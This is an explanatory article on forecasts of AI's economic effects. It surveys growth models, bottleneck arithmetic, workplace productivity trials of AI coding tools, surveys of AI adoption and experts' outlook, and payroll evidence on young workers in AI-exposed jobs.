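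Growth then settles at 18% a year in both scenarios, a rate that follows from four assumed values. A machine produces output worth 50% of its cost each year. From that, Korinek and Suh subtract 10 points for wear and tear and 4 for people's preference for consuming now rather than later. They divide the remaining 36% by 2 because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Technology doesn't improve in this calculation, so all the growth comes from building more machines.

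The result is quite sensitive to the first value. If a machine produced 30% of its cost each year, the same formula would give growth of 8%. The 18% figure also requires people to invest 56% of output indefinitely, compared with roughly a fifth in the US today. If they kept investing a fifth, growth would be zero, because all the new machines would replace worn-out ones. People would probably save more if machines earned such high returns, but full automation alone is not enough to produce 18% growth.

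In the baseline scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do every task. Automation helps workers at first, because plentiful machine output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, until some have to compete with machines directly. From then on, a worker earns only what a machine doing the same work would earn. With the country's initial capital, this direct competition begins when machines can do about 82% of tasks. It begins later if the country has built more machines by then.

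Wages fall to about 64% below their starting level and stay there while output keeps growing. Cunningham lists a fall of about 85% for this scenario, but that figure comes from a separate illustration with different assumptions. Nobody becomes unemployed in the model, so a forecast of the unemployment rate would not show the harm to workers from lower wages.

Wages don't have to collapse if some tasks can never be automated. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year, and output grows by about 2%. Under Korinek and Suh's long-run formula, wages keep rising as long as this share shrinks by less than 18% a year, so even fast automation can be good for workers if some tasks always remain for them. In the fourth scenario, machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover from about year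 9, once there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on growth. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, growth eventually stops. If AI automates enough of research, output becomes infinite in finite time. This can't literally happen, but it shows how strong the feedback is in the equations. The 18% figure includes neither effect.

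### Epoch AI's GATE model

Korinek and Suh assume a date for full automation. *GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, derives the pace of automation from spending on computing power. The money pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. Some of the computing power trains AI, and more training lets AI do more kinds of tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks, and part of what they produce pays for more computing power.

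The model's builders assume that AI can do any task once it has enough computing power, even without a robot body. They also assume by default that people whose tasks AI takes over can move straight into the remaining ones. But they hold general productivity constant, so AI research improves only chips and AI software, not medicine or materials.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, a common definition of "explosive" growth, requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks.

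These results depend heavily on investment. In the model, an imaginary planner who knows how AI will develop chooses the spending that makes people best off over time. For 2025, the model's first year, the planner chose $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Actual spending was far lower. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was for $500 billion. The default settings also give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call "extremely unlikely".

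Their team added three optional changes to try to make the model more realistic: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three switched on, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

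### What the modellers themselves expect

Epoch AI said in its publicity for GATE that the model "predicts" 30% annual growth. Erdil himself doesn't forecast that for the next ten years, but he wrote that the model gives such numbers "with some reasonable parameter values". Cunningham quotes both statements.

The 30% forecast is therefore conditional on GATE's assumptions. Someone who gave those assumptions a 10% chance of being right, and expected 3% growth otherwise, would have a mean forecast of 5.7% but would still think 3% the most likely outcome.

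Erdil's disclaimer doesn't bring his view close to Acemoglu's, since his doubts are largely about timing. When Epoch AI announced *GATE* (2025), it likewise advised readers to treat the results as a description of how AI could affect growth and not to rely on the exact numbers. Potlogea and Ho reject only near-certainty, such as putting the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99%. That claim is much weaker and much easier to defend than a prediction of 30% growth by 2035.

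### Bottlenecks and the last few tasks

Economists who doubt these growth rates mostly point to work that AI can't do. The oldest version of the argument is Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts towards work that improves slowly. The OECD group allowed for this shift in its estimates. If the shift goes far enough, the whole economy grows at close to the pace of its slowest parts.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls these parts "weak links". For example, the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however well the other parts worked. Jones also points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two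 at least* (2026) asks whether anyone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become would have predicted fifty more years of 2% growth.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all. At any value below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of some tasks.

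An elasticity of 0.5 is easy to work with. If all tasks have equal weight, output is then

**Output = number of tasks ÷ (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + 1/y₃ + …)**

where each y is the amount of one task that the economy gets done. Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over ten tasks and each produces one unit. Every y is 10, the bottom line adds up to 1, and output is 10.

If AI does five of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, their terms fall to zero and the denominator falls to 0.5, so output doubles to 20. If the 50 workers from those tasks then move to the other five, each of these has 20 workers, the denominator falls to 0.25, and output rises to 40, four times the original. When AI does nine of the ten tasks, output rises tenfold if workers stay where they are and a hundredfold if all 100 work on the last task.

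Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a general formula for workers who stay put, and a formula in Korinek and Suh covers workers who move. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which makes bottlenecks tighter:

| Share of human tasks that becomes free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
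|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7 times | 720 times |

When no human task is left, the denominator of the formula is zero and labour no longer limits output. In practice machines are never free, so output depends on how many there are, and the economy can keep building more. Korinek and Suh get sustained growth of 18% a year in this case. If even one human task is left, output may be enormous, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at that task.

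The same arithmetic explains how GATE can produce such high growth with only 30% of tasks automated. Its default elasticity is about 0.6. If workers move freely, making 30% of tasks free multiplies the economy's effective labour by about 2.5. If this happens over five years, effective labour grows by about 20% a year. Growth at that stage comes mostly from the speed of automation and would fade if automation stopped at 30%.

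### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines did 33% of tasks in the US private economy in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Growth didn't take off over those 73 years, which is probably the best historical evidence for weak links. They also found that TFP growth since 1950 would have been 87% lower if machines had kept improving but never taken on new tasks.

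The second finding weakens Jones's point about transistors, though. Most of the growth came from machines taking on more kinds of work, while faster computers mainly improved work that machines already did. AI could greatly extend the range of tasks that machines do. The estimates are also rough, because Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

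They then considered what would happen if AI could do all cognitive work, about a third of GDP, in unlimited amounts. Output would rise by only 18% at their elasticity of 0.3, or by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5. These figures assume that the displaced office workers produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same equation would give a gain of about 48% at an elasticity of 0.3. The real gain at that elasticity would fall somewhere between 18% and 48%, because an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician.

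In Jones and Tonetti's full simulations, workers can move, and automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. In the first simulation, machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the past. Growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. For the next 75 years, growth is almost the same whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually do everything, so economists couldn't tell from growth statistics which future to expect.

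In the second simulation, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, well above the current US rate. It passes 6% in 2030, approaches 10% in 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

The numbers come from a draft dated March 2026, with a warning that they may change, and some apparently have. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, quotes 13% growth by 2040 from the fastest case. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because automation could come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow for. This objection seems reasonable for the first simulation, which takes its pace of automation from decades when no machine could write software or hold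 a conversation. The objection is less convincing for the second, which already assumes the whole economy automates as fast as its fastest industry.

### Slow diffusion

Even if AI can do a task, people may take years to hand the task over to it. In the arithmetic above, a task that nobody has yet automated holds back output as much as one that nobody can automate. GATE leaves out this delay, as Potlogea and Ho acknowledge.

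In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test, instant discovery only cuts the total from ten years to eight.

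*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet and argues that its use in safety-critical work will lag decades behind invention. A delay that long greatly lowers annual growth. If automating half of all tasks quadruples output, growth averages about 15% a year when the change takes ten years and under 3% when it takes fifty.

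But people can shorten many of these delays. Kapoor and colleagues themselves ask whether computer simulation could replace part of drug testing, and whether regulators could work differently. AI Frontiers suggests that AI, unlike electricity, might speed up its own adoption by taking over compliance work and helping with regulatory approvals. New firms can also avoid reorganising by building their work around AI from the start. The case for slow diffusion therefore looks strong for hospitals and courts, but weaker for software or online services.

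Kapoor and colleagues also question whether AI can yet automate research, as the most explosive growth models require. AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they first tested AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. Those results apply to the AI models tested, and the group plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

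### Besiroglu's reply to the economists

Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on GATE and now runs the company Mechanize, thinks economists are extrapolating from the wrong history. According to *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, an account of a seminar at Stanford in October 2025, he argues that economists usually study what happens when an existing technology gets cheaper and spreads. They have much less to say about technologies with entirely new abilities, and no earlier technology could replace human labour in general.

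Besiroglu also thinks they put too much weight on the decades since the Second World War, when growth was steady. Over a much longer period, growth sped up because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop ended when richer families began having fewer children, so the number of workers stopped rising with output. If AI can do people's work, society can again turn output into more workers by building AI systems.

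A rough calculation shows how fast that could be. A data-centre chip costing about $50,000 does roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If software could use the chip as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons, the chip could earn back its price within a year, and reinvesting the money would double the AI workforce every year. In Korinek and Suh's terms, a machine would produce at least 100% of its cost each year instead of 50%, and their formula would give growth of 43%.

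The calculation holds only if a chip's work stays as valuable as a person's work is today. If chips could do only office work, the price of that work would fall as chips multiplied, and electricians and nurses would become the bottleneck. Besiroglu's reply is therefore effective against someone who assumes that AI will resemble earlier technologies, but much less so against Jones and Tonetti, whose own model produces explosive growth once machines can do everything. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

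### What each side has to defend

Someone who forecasts double-digit growth within 10 or 15 years has to argue that AI and robots will take over most human work in that time, and that firms, customers and governments will allow it. For the growth to last, machines must also do nearly all the remaining work, including caring for patients, rewiring old buildings and running kindergarten classes (three of Jones and Tonetti's examples). Such growth would also require far more investment than today, and neither energy nor minerals could become the new bottleneck. Evidence that AI is superb at mathematics or programming supports only part of this argument.

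Bottlenecks alone can't justify a forecast of growth near 2% or 3%. Even at Jones and Tonetti's low elasticity of 0.3, automating 90% of human tasks multiplies output 27 times if workers can move to the remaining tasks. Spread over 30 years, that is growth of more than 11% a year. A forecaster who expects slow growth therefore has to argue that AI will automate well under 90% of tasks, that automation will take much longer than 30 years, or that most displaced workers won't be able to do the remaining jobs.

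## Workplace trials and the scarcity of experience with advanced AI

Researchers can directly measure how much time AI saves on real work, which is true of few other inputs to these forecasts. They have measured it most often among programmers, who took up AI early and whose work leaves detailed records. The results range from a 19% slowdown to nearly three times as much activity. Some of that spread comes from better tools and different programmers, but much of it is due to differences in what researchers counted as output.

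### A trial that surprised the experts

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reported the slowdown after a trial at METR with 16 programmers who had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They defined the tasks before the random assignment, so they couldn't look more productive by writing longer code or splitting up their work.

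Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, with a cash reward for accuracy. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the economists predicted an average of 61 minutes with AI, the machine-learning experts 62 and the programmers 76. The actual figure was 119. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut the time to about 80 minutes.

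Two professions that often disagree about AI made almost the same forecast, and both missed by nearly 60 percentage points. The trial was small, and the true slowdown could be anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the saving they expected. Earlier trials had supported the experts' view that AI would save time. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, found that 96 Google engineers did a complex task about 21% faster with AI, though the margin of error was wide. The 56% gain that Aghion and Bunel used in their growth forecast came from a trial in which programmers built a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues point out that this is unlike most programming, and that the AI's training data probably contained many similar programs.

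Screen recordings help to explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Their projects were on average ten years old, with over a million lines of code and strict standards, and the AI lacked much of the programmers' unwritten knowledge. The slowdown was also larger on the tasks the programmers knew best. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against generalising, since people starting new projects or working on unfamiliar code might save a good deal of time.

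The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is harder to explain by the setting. They had just spent weeks using the tools, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for speed.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. By February, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for those ten and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. Both margins of error include no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

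METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back certain tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 80% of the time on four of them and nothing on the other six. The true saving across all ten is 32%. If the programmer keeps three of those four out of the trial, the remaining seven tasks show a saving of only 11%.

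METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent (an AI system that carries out a task by itself) was running, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken. METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

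A programmer's refusal to give up AI doesn't prove that it saves time. The programmers in the first trial also liked it, even though it was slowing them down. One participant in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber, which could be about effort as much as speed. Still, METR's interviews suggest that most of the reluctance came from people expecting AI to save them more time than it used to.

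Randomised trials are normally the best evidence on whether something works, but workplace trials of AI get harder to run as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to join a group that works without it. A forecaster who accepts only randomised evidence will therefore tend to use estimates of AI's benefits that are old, too low or both. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials with fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

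### From lines of code to software that people use

Company records avoid some of these problems, since nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Colleagues usually review a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program, before merging it.

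Little changed when the officer announced the goal, and the company came close to reaching it only in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they first started using AI, and the gain kept growing as they used it more. With strict controls for other changes in the same months, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, so AI may not explain the whole doubling. The new pull requests were larger than earlier ones, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

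Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. This is reassuring, but it wouldn't yet reflect problems that take years to surface, such as code that nobody fully understands.

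He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for as much AI as its developers wanted. The developers also chose when to start using it and how much to use it. The gains were concentrated in newer parts of the company's code and barely visible in the oldest, which fits METR's finding of a slowdown on large, mature projects.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each new AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to be using AI by 2026 were using it privately. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding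 agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

The gains shrink at each stage between writing code and publishing a finished version, or release:

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gains shrink again once the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Developers have published more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, such as a bank's system for automating loan approvals.

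These results support the weak-link argument that Jones and others make about the whole economy. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort in the later stages, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. This is one of the few direct measurements of something economists mostly have to assume. But it reflects how people made software up to 2026. Code review is one of the human bottlenecks, and the company that He and colleagues studied was already automating it.

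A growth forecast built from tasks depends heavily on which output is measured. If developers work the same hours as before, 2.8 times as many commits means 64% less labour per commit, while 1.3 times as many releases means 23% less labour per release. Using 64% instead of 23% in Acemoglu's formula gives nearly three times as much growth from software. Acemoglu's own figure of 27% is close to the one for releases, although it came from much older AI and different jobs. Releases are closer to what customers get, though commits are a better guide to what AI can do.

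People's estimates of how much AI helps them also depend on what they are asked to estimate. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than usual for a project that hardly needs one.

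Executives who look at a whole company report much smaller gains. In the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, finance chiefs said AI raised their companies' labour productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025, and they expected 3.0% in 2026. A programmer who reports a doubling and a finance chief who reports 1.8% could both be right, because most employees at these companies aren't engineers and many hardly use AI.

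### How many people have used advanced AI at work

Few people have first-hand experience of advanced AI, which here means agents that can complete, with little supervision, work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is easy to miss because the usual adoption figures are high. According to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), Gallup found that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. But Gallup counts anyone who uses it at least a few times a year. A quarterly tracker run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asks about the previous week, and Poleg reports that its figure for the same quarter was nearly four in ten.

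The St. Louis Fed found that 43.0% of US workers used AI for their jobs in early 2026, but spent only 5.2% of all US work hours using it. That comes to about 12% of the average user's working time, or five hours in a 40-hour week. Adoption in the six European countries in the survey ranged from 25.6% in Italy to 36.3% in Britain.

None of these figures measures how many people hand whole jobs to an agent. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists in which more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

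| Kind of use | Share | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| At work, at least a few times a year | 52% of US workers | Second quarter of 2026 | Semafor |
| For work, in the past week | Nearly 40% of employed US adults | Second quarter of 2026 | Poleg |
| At work, frequently | 30% of US workers | Second quarter of 2026 | Semafor |
| At work, daily | 15% of US workers | Second quarter of 2026 | Semafor |
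| Time spent using AI | 5.2% of US work hours | January–February 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
| Coding agents in research | 20% of social scientists surveyed | February–March 2026 | PolicyViz |

A writer could call AI common at work by citing the 52%, or marginal by citing the 5.2%, without getting anything wrong. All these measures are rising, though. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported that in late 2024, 27% of workers had used AI for work in the previous week. Gallup's figure for daily use was still 10% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

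The share of workers who delegate a day's work to an agent is probably far below the 15% who use AI daily, since people mostly use AI at work for writing, editing and research. Even those who do delegate haven't done so for long. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) dates the emergence of coding agents as a distinct kind of tool to the first half of 2025. The technical workers in METR's survey had been programming for 12 years on average and using agents for seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many developers saw as a big step forward for agents, came out only in November 2025 and February 2026.

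This experience is also concentrated in certain industries. In Gallup's 2025 figures, 76% of employees in technology had used AI at work, compared with 58% in finance, 57% in professional services, 38% in manufacturing, 37% in healthcare and 33% in retail (HR Grapevine, 2025). In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that adoption also depends closely on how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI.

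Even among people with similar jobs, some use AI for far more of their tasks than others, so two economists in the same department could have very different impressions of it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that at least a fifth of workers in 80% of occupations use AI. But in most of the jobs and tasks it has reached, fewer than half of workers use it. The exposure ratings that growth forecasters rely on explain only about half of the variation in use between workers.

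Forecasters who rely on published studies instead of their own experience are usually judging old AI. Acemoglu's forecast, whose journal version appeared in 2025, drew on trials of tools from 2023 or earlier. METR published its first trial within months of finishing it, but by late 2026 the models in it were well over a year old. A paper by He and colleagues came out three months after its data ended, about as fast as such research gets. METR also points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are from 2025 or later. Surveys tend to show larger gains from AI than experiments do, but this doesn't prove that users exaggerate, because the surveys also cover better AI.

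### Whether experience changes forecasts

If lack of experience explains why some experts expect little from AI, experts who use it more should forecast larger effects. No published survey seems to have compared experts' own use of AI with their economic forecasts, so the evidence is indirect.

Comparisons between professions suggest that experience with advanced AI makes little difference to broad forecasts. The staff of AI companies probably use more advanced AI than almost anyone. Yet in the survey by Karger and colleagues, the staff's median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year, the same as the economists'. Opinions differed more within each group than between groups. In METR's first trial, the machine-learning experts' forecasts were no more accurate than the economists'.

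Experience seems to affect how people rate AI's usefulness in their own work. In METR's survey, heavier and longer-standing users reported larger gains. This may be because people learn what AI can do with practice, or because those who gain more use it more. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects that they adjusted their answers because they knew how badly programmers had misjudged their speed in its first trial, though it also considers that they may have adjusted too far.

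Confidence in AI can fall even as people use it more. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of nearly 14,000 workers in 19 countries by the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Regular AI use rose by 13% during 2025, while confidence in the technology's usefulness fell by 18%. The newer users may have been more sceptical to begin with, or people may have become disappointed as they used it more.

A better test would be to give a random half of a group of economists a few months of training and practice with AI agents, then compare the two halves' forecasts. Random assignment would separate the effect of experience from the effect of people who expect a lot from AI being more likely to try it.

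### How mathematicians' outlook changed in 2026

Mathematics shows how quickly experts can change their minds when AI improves in their own field. In February, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted Fields Medalist Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because no language model had plausibly come up with a genuinely new idea. The post didn't disagree, but warned that this could change quickly. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) still rated AI nowhere near experienced academic mathematicians. But by October, *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) said that language models could produce a decent new result within an hour with little or no human help, and that mathematicians could no longer work in the old way.

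Later that month, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. They asked whether the chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down since mid-July. It had gone down for 69.9% (Radar Digital, *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 2026) and up for only 9% (Romero, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, 2026). About 76% thought AI would make it harder to get a tenure-track job, and 77% felt less motivated to do research. The survey came out before a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

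The respondents were volunteers who don't represent all young mathematicians, and unhappy people may have been more likely to answer. The question about staying in mathematics also didn't mention AI, at least in the wording Romero quotes. Young scientists can lose faith in an academic career for other reasons. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 young biomedical researchers after the US government cut science funding in early 2025. The share who thought they were likely to stay in academia had fallen by 22 percentage points in six months. Still, most of the mathematicians said in response to a separate question that AI would hurt their job prospects, so AI probably explains a good part of the change among them.

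Radar Digital reports that 81% of them had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to.

For most respondents, any change in outlook can't have come from AI doing their own research. Of those who described how they used it, 85% had searched the literature with it and 54% had used it to prove specific results, but only 13% had generated a complete proof. They had mostly watched AI solve other people's problems. Unlike most economists reading about those problems in the news, a mathematician can judge how hard they were, so knowing the field may matter as much as using the tool.

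Many in this group took AI seriously without being enthusiastic about it. About 55% of those who used it for research disliked doing so. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report, more than 60% of the users paid for a subscription themselves, and about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month, mostly for fear of falling behind.

Even in mathematics, substantial use of AI is still uncommon. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the field's main preprint site between March and August 2026. Authors disclosed using AI in 11% of the papers and said it made a substantive mathematical contribution in 5%. The true shares are probably higher, because some authors don't disclose their use of AI.

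### What direct experience is worth

People who use advanced AI every day can see abilities that others miss, partly because a brief trial shows little. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a developer who judged AI by the first month would have seen a gain of about 12%, but with continued use the gain eventually became several times larger. An economist who tried a chatbot in 2024 and found it unreliable may still be picturing that chatbot when asked about 2030. The enthusiasts' advice to use the latest tools seems right on this point.

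But users are poor judges of how much they gain. The programmers in METR's first trial were wrong by about 40 percentage points. In its later survey, METR examined seven people who had claimed, on two or more questions, that the value of their work had increased at least tenfold. It could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent also thought that AI had already raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so the results don't contradict each other, but the gap is a reason to discount such estimates.

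Users' impressions may also not apply to other people, even in the same job. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 programmers in which the less experienced used AI most, but only experienced ones became more productive. A study by He and colleagues, by contrast, found similar gains at every level of seniority. Generative AI has advanced furthest in software, so a programmer who extrapolates to nursing or construction is starting from an unusual case.

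The effects on the wider economy are even harder for an individual worker to see. A developer who finishes a project in half the time can't tell whether the company will cut staff or take on more projects, because that depends on how much work customers want at the lower price. One of the mathematicians in DeepTech's account compared $40,000 a year for a postdoc with $2,000 worth of AI for a professor, and concluded that universities would hire fewer young researchers. They might, but universities also need people to teach. In February 2026, Gallup found that frequent users said AI made them more productive, but it found little evidence that AI had fundamentally changed how their organisations worked.

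Recent, heavy use of AI should count for a lot in judging what it can do now, especially if other people can check the results, but for less in forecasting GDP or unemployment in ten years, which also depend on prices, investment and how quickly organisations change. Economists study those things, but many may have an outdated idea of the AI whose effects they are forecasting. Few people know both subjects well, because good agents are so new and most of their regular users work in technology.

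## Employment records and the conflicting readings of them

Economists have used payroll and tax records, which cover millions of people, to look for job losses caused by AI. They compare jobs that AI can do much of with jobs that it can't. Few have found widespread losses so far. In the US and Denmark, though, fewer young people now work in several of the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

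### The gap among young American workers

Most of the argument is about *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from ADP, a large payroll company. The study sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and follows employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

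Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89, but there would be 110 if those jobs had grown as much as the others. The shortfall is 21 out of 110, or 19%, the study's headline figure. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The headline figure was 13% in August 2025 and 16% that November (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), but both came from comparing workers within the same firm, and the 19% doesn't. By the new measure the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four points since then, not by the six points between 13% and 19%. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain that they changed the measure because,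 after they improved their data processing, the within-firm results depended more on how they set up the calculation, though they still pointed the same way. The within-firm comparison was useful because it ruled out one alternative explanation, that exposed young people happened to work for firms that were struggling anyway.

The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Since 2022, young workers in the most exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, as have workers in other jobs. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help do tasks themselves.

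### The same decline in Denmark

Exposure ratings don't show whether a particular employer uses AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official employment records up to December 2024. Early-career jobs declined in Denmark too, including in software development, customer support, law and marketing. But the share of young workers changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

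According to the estimates, encouraging AI use could have lowered a workplace's share of early-career workers by at most about a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged it, so it could have lowered the overall share by no more than 0.14 points. The overall share actually fell by about 0.6 points, so AI adoption could explain up to about a quarter of the decline. The best estimate is that it explains none of it.

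This is probably the best evidence against blaming AI, but it has gaps. The records end before coding agents were in wide use, and encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than giving their work to an agent. Employers might also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. Young people would then have lost out even at workplaces that hadn't adopted it, and Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would hide an effect. But the early end date can't explain everything, because in the American payroll data about 13 points of the current 20-point gap between the most and least exposed jobs had already opened up by 2024.

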